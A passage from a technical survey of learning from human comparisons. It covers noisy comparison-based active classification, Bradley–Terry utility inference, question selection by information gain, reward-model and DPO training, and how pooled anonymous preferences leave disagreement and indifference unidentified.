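Xu and colleagues allow errors in both labels and comparisons. They compare the answers with those of h*, the best classifier in the class, under three conditions:

- **Adversarial label noise.** A share ν of the labels disagree with h*, in any pattern.
- **Tsybakov label noise.** If a classifier h differs from h* on a share p of the items, its error rate is higher by at least μpᵏ, where μ is positive and the exponent k, usually written κ, is at least 1. At κ = 1, wrong classifiers are relatively easy to detect. A larger κ allows more nearly random labels close to the boundary.
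- **Adversarial comparison noise.** For a random pair of items, there is a probability ν′ that the person prefers an item outside the target to one inside it. Misranking two acceptable items doesn't count.

Their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the items with the Quicksort algorithm, using the noisy comparisons.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of equal size.
3. Run a binary search over the groups. At each step, ask for the labels of a few random items in one group and take the majority.
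4. Label everything above the group at the cut-off "yes" and everything below it "no". Give the items in that group their majority label.

With 1,000 routes in 20 groups and nine labels for each group it checks, the search takes about 45 labels. The majority vote protects it from occasional wrong labels. But sorting the routes takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, so Xu and colleagues build the procedure into existing active learners, which sort only the items whose labels are still in doubt.

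The table compares query counts with and without comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large the region of disagreement remains as the candidates approach h*.

| Label noise | Labels, if the learner uses only labels | Labels, if it also uses comparisons | Labels and comparisons together |
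|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with ν at most about ε | dθ | A constant | dθ |
| Tsybakov | dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | θ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) + dθ |

Under adversarial noise, comparisons replace most of the labels but don't reduce the total number of queries. Under Tsybakov noise they can also reduce the total, because the dimension d is added to the other factors in the bound instead of multiplying them. For half-spaces with a suitable distribution of items, θ drops out of the bounds. With d = 20, κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, a learner using only labels then needs on the order of 2,000 queries, while one that also uses comparisons needs about 120, of which about 100 are labels.

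No method can do much better. Xu and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, any method needs at least (1/ε)^(2κ−2) log(1/δ) labels just to find the cut-off, and at least that many plus d log(1/ε) queries in total.

However, the comparisons have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a ranking of 100 routes wrongly puts ten unacceptable routes just above ten acceptable ones. Only 100 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, about 2%, but every possible cut-off misclassifies at least ten routes. Xu and colleagues prove that even the best cut-off can have an error as high as √ν′. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, a learner that uses labels only to find the cut-off therefore needs ν′ to be at most 1 in 10,000. Comparisons between items far apart in the ranking should rarely be wrong, which helps, but none of the studies of human accuracy above found an error rate close to that low.

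### Learners that abstain instead of guessing

Wrong comparisons are even more dangerous for Kane and colleagues' method, which infers labels from the directions in which the score rises. If the person wrongly ranks p above q, the robot may point its cone the wrong way and label every point inside it "yes". *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* adapts the method so that, with high probability, the learner makes no errors, though it may answer "I don't know" on a share ε of the items.

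The paper first assumes that each answer is correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ, and that repeating a question gives the same answer. The learner asks about extra items and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. With high probability, every item in this ranking is within a distance of its true place proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. When this holds, any two items far enough apart in the ranking are in the right order. The learner uses this to select a small set of items whose labels and comparisons are very likely to be correct, infers other labels from them, and repeats the process.

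If the inference dimension is k, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to (k/λ¹⁰) log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors and the dependence on the allowed chance of failure. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the bound rises by a factor of about a million. With labels alone, no finite number is enough to make the learner this reliable for points on a circle, even if it may abstain on half of them.

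A fixed minimum accuracy is unrealistic for items that are nearly equal, so the paper also considers answers that become no better than chance as the difference in score approaches zero. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model behaves this way, with κ = 2. At that value, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, even for half-planes, so comparisons no longer give the logarithmic saving. Their main advantage is then that they let the learner recognise which items it can't classify reliably.

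## Inferring what one person wants from noisy comparisons

Knowing which items a person accepts is not enough when a decision involves a trade-off. Suppose a robot can make a delivery by a bridge or by a road. The delivery is fast if the bridge is open and slow if it is closed, while the road always takes a moderate time. The person would accept any of these deliveries, so the best route depends on how much better fast is than moderate, and moderate than slow. A utility, often called a reward in machine learning, is a number for how much a person values an item.

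A learner that estimates utilities can also use inconsistent answers. People tend to waver more between items of similar value, so if someone picks a short summary over a long one nine times out of ten, the learner can treat the tenth answer as evidence of how much more they value the short one. A learner looking for a set has to treat that answer as a mistake.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is the usual way to express this. The chance that a person picks x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities:

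P(x over y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function. The chance that the person chooses x over y is 50% when the two utilities are equal, 73% when x is worth 1 more than y, 88% when it is worth 2 more, and over 99% when it is worth 5 more.

Suppose an assistant is writing a summary for one of two possible users. User A values a short summary at 2 and a long one at 0, while user B values the short one at 0 and the long one at 1. The assistant considers A and B equally likely and asks, "Short or long?" User A would answer "short" with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and user B with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If the answer is "short", Bayes' rule gives

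P(user A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

The answer "long" would have lowered the probability of user A to about 0.14.

A learner that assumed perfect answers would have ruled out user B after hearing "short" once. Here user B remains possible, so later answers can correct for a mistaken one. If the assistant asks again and hears "short" again, the probability of user A rises to about 0.91. This figure is correct only if the user considers the question afresh each time.

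### Choosing comparisons by expected information

A good question to a perfect teacher splits the remaining candidates in half. When a user's answers are noisy, an even split can be misleading, since the assistant may be unable to predict the answer simply because the user doesn't care. The answer is useful only if it depends on which candidate matches the user's preferences.

Expected information gain measures this:

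expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the user were known).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For "Short or long?", the assistant's uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. If it knew which user it had, the uncertainty would average 0.68 bits, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. The table compares this question with three others:

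| Comparison | Chance that user A picks the first | Chance that user B picks the first | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long summary | 88% | 27% | 0.30 bits |
| Very short or very long summary | 98% | 12% | 0.66 bits |
| Accurate or inaccurate summary | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two typefaces that neither user cares about | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A learner that always asked the question whose answer it could predict least would ask about the typefaces and learn nothing. Making the difference in length larger more than doubles the expected gain, because each user then answers more reliably.

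*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing which pairs to compare, with the aim of helping teachers rank essays. In simulations with low to moderate noise, choosing pairs by their entropy recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, did better. This may be because an unpredictable answer often reveals little about the items when answers are very noisy. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips had little effect on the ranking.

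Choosing pairs well also matters in training language models, where human comparisons are expensive. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, find that pairing replies at random is inefficient when the budget is small. Their best method combines an approximate measure of information gain with a Swiss tournament, which usually matches competitors with similar records. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reports strong results from fewer annotations when the learner chooses the pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels that is specific to each problem rather than based on the worst case.

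Most of these rules use earlier answers to choose the next pair, but labelling projects often can't work that way. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers often assemble comparisons in batches before anyone labels them, because coordinating the labellers is costly. The paper shows that a single matrix captures the effect of the choice of batch. This matrix measures how precisely the batch estimates the quantities that matter for the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that methods of this kind often rely on simple local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are.

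People may also leave a question unanswered. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore multiplies the expected gain by the chance of a response, which it estimates from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options. If a question would yield 0.5 bits but only 40% of people answer it, its weighted gain is 0.2 bits. A question that would yield 0.3 bits and that 90% of people answer is better, with a weighted gain of 0.27 bits.

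### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot often has some evidence before it asks anything. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. If the robot assumes these demonstrations accurately reflect what the person wants, it starts with a wrong belief about distance to people and has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

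Merker and colleagues use an existing method to detect which features the person neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the other features, treats the neglected weights as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple, have weights near zero. When it selects questions by expected information, it then tends to choose comparisons that differ on the neglected features. Across 20 simulated settings, this improved the measured reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%.

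They also tested whether it helps to tell the person what the robot is unsure about. Twelve people answered questions with and without the corrected starting belief, and with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, though participants showed no significant preference for them in their overall rankings. The researchers had given participants their goals, and the robot knew exactly which feature needed attention, so real use would probably be harder.

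The explanations have a drawback. If someone compares two movements only by distance to people, the answer can't show how much that distance matters relative to the laptop. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method made it level off at a lower reward than it did without them.

### Language models that question the user

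In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a language model to choose its own comparisons. A simulated user's utility for a film is a weighted sum of the film's eight attributes, with the weights hidden from the model. The model chooses ten comparisons between films the user has seen, then recommends one of 40 others.

Li and colleagues wrote a conventional program that updates its beliefs with a Bradley–Terry likelihood and picks the question with the highest expected gain. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate the program's questions and write down its estimates of the weights. Training raised the model's score from 50.4 to 90.0, on a scale where 100 is the best film and a random choice scores about 50. The program scored 92.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's published results, scored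 84.3.

A model trained to imitate the questions without writing down the estimates found the user's favourite among the 40 films 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the full version. Its questions gathered much of the information, but it couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. A version that wrote down estimates but was trained on a program that asked random questions reached 17.6%.

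The method needs an explicit list of what might matter to the user, and the skill did not transfer to an unfamiliar type of puzzle. The simulated user never made mistakes, but the program assumed some noise, so it sometimes wasted a question by repeating a comparison to check the answer.

*BED-LLM* (2025) describes each user's tastes in a paragraph of text instead of a list of weights. One language model simulates the user, and another asks questions chosen for how much information they are expected to provide. Across 200 such profiles, choosing questions this way produced better film recommendations than just prompting the model to ask questions. The benefit was clearest when the two models came from different families, because they were then less likely to share the same habits.

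Studies with real people suggest that a model can learn a lot about someone without learning what they would choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model predicted people's answers with and without transcripts of interviews with them. With full transcripts, its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.9% in a group of 20 people and rose from 36.5% to 40.2% in a group of 26. Both differences were well within the margin of error. In the larger group, guessing the other participants' most common answer was slightly more accurate, at 42.6%.

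*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which includes a study with 34 participants, concludes that data from many users can reveal which qualities people tend to care about, such as the level of detail, but not what a particular user prefers for each quality. An assistant could use such data to choose what to ask each user.

The assistant also has to decide when to stop asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a task with n features on which a user may have preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest. The user's benefit depends on how closely the result matches their preferences and how many questions they had to answer, so the best k can be well below n.

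### The missing reference point

The assistant can't learn from comparisons whether user A would accept either summary, however well it chooses them, just as a full ranking couldn't show which routes were acceptable. Adding 10 to both utilities, for example, changes them from (2, 0) to (12, 10) but leaves the probability of every answer the same.

Suppose the user accepts a summary when its utility is above 5. Two summaries with utilities of 2 and 0 are both unacceptable, while two with utilities of 12 and 10 are both acceptable. If the assistant starts out considering these two cases equally likely, it will still consider them equally likely however many times the user compares the summaries.

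A single accept-or-reject question can distinguish the two cases. If acceptance is noisy in the same way as comparisons, the user accepts the short summary with probability σ(2 − 5) ≈ 0.05 in one case and σ(12 − 5) ≈ 0.999 in the other. An answer of "accept" raises the probability that both summaries are acceptable from 0.50 to about 0.95.

This holds only if the threshold stays the same. If the threshold also rises by 10, the chance of acceptance returns to 0.05. The answer therefore measures a summary's utility only relative to the threshold. If someone became stricter after seeing several excellent summaries, their earlier answers would be misleading.

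### Training language models on choices and on labels

Developers commonly train language models on pairwise choices between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to the choices, then train the language model to produce high-reward replies while staying close to its starting behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

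The missing constant remains in DPO. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ideal DPO training recovers each reply's utility plus a constant that can differ from one prompt to the next. The trained model then gives reply y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(U(x, y)/β),

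where π₀ is the starting model, U is the utility and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one.

Suppose the starting model writes short and long summaries equally often, and β is 1. After training on user A's choices, it writes short ones 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both utilities multiplies both exponentials by e¹⁰, which cancels out, so the figure is still 88%. But the constant matters if the model can also decline, ask for clarification or pass the request to a person, because that choice depends on whether its best reply is good enough.

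Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, study this problem in systems that generate N replies and return the one with the highest reward. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that such a system returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They propose giving labellers another option, to reject every reply. If Rᵢ is the utility of reply i minus the threshold for acceptance, the chance that the labeller chooses reply i is

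exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …).

The 1 stands for rejecting them all. With a threshold of 5 and utilities of 2 and 0, the user rejects both summaries about 95% of the time. With utilities of 12 and 10, the user rejects both about 0.08% of the time. In both cases, the user picks the short summary about 7.4 times as often as the long one. The extra option preserves the comparison's information and adds a zero point, so a reply is acceptable if R is positive.

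The system can then generate replies in small batches and stop when one has a high enough reward, or return nothing if none does. Rho and Lee report that this method reduced unacceptable replies by 70% when they tuned it for reliability. When they tuned it for speed in a film-review task, it was over 22% faster on average.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply fits the same formula. With one reply, the chance of a thumbs-up is exp(R)/(1 + exp(R)), which equals σ(R). Such labels can therefore help find the threshold, provided that a thumbs-up means "acceptable". A user might instead reserve it for outstanding replies, or compare the reply with what they are used to.

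Developers can't create these labels by giving the chosen reply in each pair a thumbs-up. Rho and Lee object that researchers often treat the chosen reply as desirable when the labeller may only have found it less bad than the other. With utilities of 2 and 0 and a threshold of 5, this method would give the short summary a thumbs-up 88% of the time, but the user would accept it only 5% of the time. One dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let labellers mark both replies as invalid, but its makers removed those cases before training.

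Rebalancing the data can also move the zero point. Suppose labellers reject every reply in 80% of cases, and a developer resamples the data to bring this down to 50%. By Rho and Lee's formula, every estimated R rises by ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model would then approve replies whose true R is as low as −1.39.

The threshold may vary between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to tolerate small errors in a creative task but not in a factual one. Their model estimates only the gap between each reply's value and the threshold for its prompt. That gap is enough to decide whether to send the reply, but it doesn't show which of two prompts received the more valuable reply.

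Filtering out unacceptable behaviour before anyone answers can hide the threshold of acceptability. Merker and colleagues used simulated movements because a real robot would need a safety filter, and participants would then see only acceptable behaviour. They cite research in which reward models built from such data gave too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

### When the ambiguity matters

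Learners often don't need to identify a utility exactly. In Li and colleagues' film task, each of the eight weights has ten possible values, which makes 100 million possible users. Ten answers of "yes", "no" or "no preference" can divide them into at most 59,049 groups, too few to tell every user apart. The assistant can still recommend a good film, because many different users would enjoy the same one.

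Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and gives the data it would produce with unlimited sampling. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if f gives the same data for both. The intended use is another function, g, such as the best course of action under R. The data are sufficient if

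f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In the summary example, f gives the chance of each answer to a comparison. Adding 10 to both utilities leaves f unchanged. It also leaves the better summary unchanged, so comparisons are sufficient for choosing between the two. It can change whether a summary is acceptable, so they are not sufficient for that.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to robots and other agents that receive a reward at each step. The value of a route is the total of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. The table gives their results for comparisons:

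| What the person compares | Assumption about the answers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of routes, without noise | The person always picks the higher total | The scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything but the order of the single-step rewards and which are zero |
| Complete routes, without noise | The person always picks the higher total | At least the scale, a constant added to every total, and how each total divides among the steps |
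| Parts of routes, with noise | Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level | Nothing about steps that can occur |
| Complete routes, with noise | Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level | A constant added to every total, and how each total divides among the steps |
| Lotteries over complete routes, without noise | The person always picks the higher expected total | The scale, a constant added to every total, and how each total divides among the steps |

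No comparison reveals the reward for a step that can never occur.

The robot at the start of this section shows the difference between these sources. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 2, a slow one 0 and a moderate one m. The bridge is open half the time, so trying it has an expected utility of 1. The robot should take the road if m is above 1 and try the bridge if m is below 1. From noiseless comparisons, the robot can learn only that fast beats moderate and moderate beats slow, which is consistent with both m = 0.5 and m = 1.5.

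We can answer the question directly by asking the person to compare lotteries: "Would you rather have a moderate delivery for certain, or an even chance of a fast or slow one?" We can also answer it from noisy comparisons, because how often the person picks moderate over slow depends on m. They would pick moderate 62% of the time if m is 0.5 and 82% if m is 1.5.

Noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on the size of the gap. To infer the gap, the learner needs many independent answers to each comparison to measure the error rate, and it has to know the noise level. If someone picks x over y 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9 at the standard noise level but 5.9 if the person is twice as noisy.

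We can learn more about what a person wants by comparing parts of routes, because one of the parts can be empty. An empty route has a total value of zero, so comparing it with a single step shows whether that step is better than doing nothing. This gives us a reference point, much as the option to reject every reply does. That point is the threshold for acceptance only if the person accepts exactly those things that are better than nothing.

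Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless if the aim is to find the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, for the reason the bridge example illustrates. They also prove that two sources reveal more together than either does alone if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. For example, accept-or-reject answers about the short summary reveal how far it is from the threshold but nothing about the long one. Comparisons reveal the gap between the two summaries, so combining them with those answers reveals how far each summary is from the threshold.

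### Why rankings are easier to recover than utilities

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. With finite data, a learner has to pick one of the many preferences or utilities that fit the answers so far, and its picks may not get closer to the true one as answers accumulate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert's *Preference Identification* (2017) studies an experimenter who offers a person one pair after another and, after each answer, picks a preference that fits all the answers so far.

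Suppose the items are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and the experimenter compares only fractions strictly between 0 and 1. However many pairs the experimenter compares, some continuous preference fits every answer but ranks 0 above 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that the experimenter's estimates can even approach complete indifference, whatever the person's true preferences.

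The estimates do approach the truth if the experimenter knows that some changes are always improvements, such as receiving more money, and considers only preferences that respect this. In the example, once the person picks 0.99 over 0.01, the experimenter can infer that the person prefers 1 to 0. Under some technical conditions, every sequence of preferences that fits the answers then converges to the person's true preference, so the experimenter can use any of them.

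Chambers and colleagues prove only that some choices of utility estimates converge. The estimates (2, 0), (0.2, 0), (0.02, 0) and so on all rank the short summary above the long one, so each fits user A's noiseless answers. But they approach (0, 0), which would mean that user A is indifferent between the summaries. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows how to avoid this when people choose between gambles for money. The experimenter gives the smallest payment a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. For many standard models of choice under uncertainty, the estimated utilities then converge whenever the estimated preferences do.

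This solution isn't available for every kind of item. Everyone prefers more money, but some users like short summaries and others like long ones, so the experimenter can't assume that either longer or shorter is better for everyone. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) relies on local strictness, which means that if x is at least as good as y, a tiny change to the two items can make x strictly better. The preferences of someone who cares only whether a delivery is on time violate this condition, because two deliveries that are both an hour early stay tied after any tiny change.

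*Recovering utility* also allows mistakes, but the probability that the person chooses the better item must exceed one half by at least a fixed margin, however close the two items are in utility. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition, because its probability approaches one half as the gap shrinks. Requiring this margin means the learner doesn't need to know how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap, but learning is slow. When items have three features and small changes in those features have a limited effect on utility, halving the error bound takes 64 times as many comparisons.

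### If the Bradley–Terry model is false

Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person picks A over B and B over C determines how often they should pick A over C. Suppose a person ranks three summaries A, B and C in that order but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever two they see. They pick A over B 90% of the time, which implies a utility gap of about 2.2. The same is true of B over C, so the gap between A and C should be about 4.4, and they should pick A over C almost 99% of the time. They actually do so 90% of the time, so no set of utilities fits all three rates.

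Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard training then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted chances are closest to the true ones. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit puts A about 1.63 above B, and B the same distance above C. It predicts that the person will pick the higher option 84% of the time in the two neighbouring pairs and 96% of the time between A and C. If A against C appears ten times as often as each of the other pairs, each gap shrinks to about 1.18, although the person's behaviour hasn't changed. The ranking is right in both cases, but the size of the gaps depends partly on which questions the learner asks, so a learner that chooses its own comparisons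 can change the utilities it recovers.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They started with choice probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model, then altered them so that no such model fit exactly but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached the same utilities in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More comparisons can't remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong model.

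They also identify a way of collecting data that always fits the model, which is to draw the better and worse replies independently for each prompt. The recovered utility of a reply is then

log(probability of drawing it as the better reply / probability of drawing it as the worse one).

A developer might build a set of comparisons by pairing replies from a strong language model with replies from a weak one and labeling the strong model's reply as better in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these comparisons perfectly, but the utility would measure how typical a reply is of the strong model. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the utilities describe what any person wants.

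Making the better reply by editing the worse one breaks this independence, so the Bradley–Terry model may not hold. It may also not hold when both replies are chosen from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets that pair the best of N candidates with a random one or the worst one. The model generally doesn't fit such data exactly, although the learned rewards approach a known target as N grows. The model can also fail when the data combine answers from people with different preferences.

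Even when the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the learner recovers the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties of the data matter, margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap in utility between two replies, and a wide margin makes it easier to get their order right. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the differences that the learner must later judge. If a dataset compares short summaries only with each other and long ones only with each other, the learner may not be able to tell how a short one compares with a long one.

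They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

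HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have wide margins but focus on safety, so they cover fewer of the differences in the test. SHP has narrower margins but much better coverage, and gives higher accuracy. Increasing N in best-of-N data involves the same tradeoff, since it widens the margins but reduces connectivity.

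## Interpreting comparisons pooled from many people

A developer asks 100 people to choose between a short summary and a long one, and 50 pick each. At least three kinds of population could produce this split:

- Everyone answers at random, picking the short summary half the time.
- There are two firm groups, one that always picks short and one that always picks long.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form has only two buttons, so people click either one.

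If people make random errors, the developer can collect more answers to average them out. If people fall into two groups with firm preferences, the assistant should find out which summary each user wants. If nobody has a preference, the developer needs to ask a better question.

Training data for language models often pool answers from many people without recording who gave each one. If each person answers once and anonymously, every answer has a 50% chance of being "short" in all three cases, whatever the others said, so we could not tell the cases apart even with a million answers.

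### What anonymous answers leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leave open. They assume that each person has a stable attitude to a given comparison, which sets the chances of three private answers: "first", "second" and "neither". "Neither" covers ties, refusals and items the person can't compare. For each person, let a be the chance of "neither" and m the chance of "first" minus the chance of "second". Three quantities describe the population:

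- μ, the average preference, is the average of m.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α, the non-binary share, is the average of a.

In the model, when the form forces a choice, each "neither" becomes "first" or "second" with equal probability. An anonymous answer is then "first" with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the data identify only μ. All three explanations of the even split have μ = 0. If people answer at random, τ and α are both 0. If there are two firm groups, τ is 1 and α is 0. If nobody has a preference, τ is 0 and α is 1.

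For a given μ, the pairs (α, τ) that fit the data are exactly those with

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of people pick the first reply, μ is 0.4. Between 0% and 60% of the private answers could then be "neither". If none are, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

The limits hold because a person's three chances add up to 1, so |m| is at most 1 − a. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ.

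Saravanan and colleagues show that every pair within the limits is possible by constructing populations that produce them. If everyone has the same m and a, τ is 0. For the largest τ, they use three groups: people who always say "first", people who always say "second", and people who never have a preference. With μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, these groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the population, and τ is 0.64. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between.

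If two populations have the same μ, any statistical test that uses only anonymous forced choices will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time. The ambiguity disappears only when everyone gives the same answer, because then μ is 1 or −1 and both τ and α must be 0.

### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Asking each person the same question twice identifies τ. If "first" is scored as +1 and "second" as −1, and a person's two answers are independent given their attitude, the product of the two scores averages m² for that person and μ² + τ over the population. Subtracting μ² leaves τ.

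We can also get τ by counting disagreements. Two answers from different people differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and two answers from the same person differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Therefore

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

| Explanation of the even split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Difference, τ/2 | "No preference", if allowed |
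|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answering | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two firm groups | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The formula also works for mixed populations. In the population of 60%, 20% and 20%, two people disagree 42% of the time. Only the 20% without a preference ever change their own answer, and they do so half the time, so people disagree with themselves 10% of the time on average. The difference is 0.32, which is half of 0.64.

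The share of people who click a "no preference" button is α, so the button lets the developer distinguish random answering from having no preference, which repeated questions can't do. The developer still needs repeated questions to distinguish random answering from two groups with firm preferences. Asking the same people twice with the button available combines the two methods, and also shows whether the same people click it both times.

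A single button doesn't show whether people find the replies equally good or can't compare them. Separate buttons for the two would.

The calculation for repeated questions assumes that people consider the question afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it seems to have a firm preference even if they first chose at random, which makes the calculated τ too large.

It is also generous to assume that people without a preference choose by a fair coin flip. If they tend to click one reply, even μ becomes uncertain. If nobody has a preference but 70% click the longer reply because it looks more thorough, the data are the same as if 70% firmly preferred it. Showing the replies in random order would cancel a habit of clicking the left-hand one, but not the longer one.

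People may disagree because they want different things or because they consistently interpret the instructions differently. A large τ doesn't show which, and Saravanan and colleagues leave that question to other evidence.

### How many answers the remedies need

Saravanan and colleagues tested the remedies on 360 simulated questions, each with a correct response. If α was above 0.15, the developer should ask for more information. Otherwise, the developer should personalise if τ was above 0.15 and average out the noise if it was not. There were 120 questions of each kind, with these values:

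| Correct response | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Average out the noise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask for more information | 0.02 | 0.35 |

All three kinds used the same 120 values of μ, so the anonymous answers couldn't distinguish them. A rule using only those answers was right a third of the time. Adding repeated questions identified the cases for personalising but not those for asking more, and adding a "no preference" option did the reverse. Either addition alone could be right on at most two-thirds of the questions. Using both reliably identified all three kinds.

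The paper also proves how many answers are enough to guarantee the correct response. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value of τ or α and its threshold, Q the number of questions, and δ the allowed chance of any mistake. For each question, it is enough to have (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) repeat pairs, (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) single comparisons and (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) answers with abstention allowed. In the test, Γ was 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. At 95% confidence, this gives:

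| Answers per question | Guarantee for one question | Guarantee for all 360 at once | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat pairs | About 9,100 | About 20,200 | 2 to 64 |
| Single comparisons | About 36,300 | About 80,800 | 512 |
| Answers with abstention allowed | About 570 | About 1,260 | 2 to 64 |

Even for one question, the guarantee requires about 140 times as many repeat pairs as the largest number used in the test. It is very conservative because it must hold for every population and allows for the worst error in each estimate.

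The test's samples were still rather small for estimating τ. By a normal approximation, random variation with 64 repeat pairs would push the estimate above the threshold for roughly 15% of the questions where the right response was to average out the noise. About 160 pairs would reduce that to around 5%. Collecting that many is feasible for a few important questions, but would be a lot of work for every pair in a large dataset. The simulated people also followed the model exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real people.

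### Recovering hidden groups

An assistant that knows people persistently disagree about one pair of summaries still doesn't know what each group wants in general. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether comparisons across many items can reveal this. They assume that a person's utility for a reply is a weighted sum of its known features. The weights, β, vary between people, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They aim to recover the distribution of β in the population.

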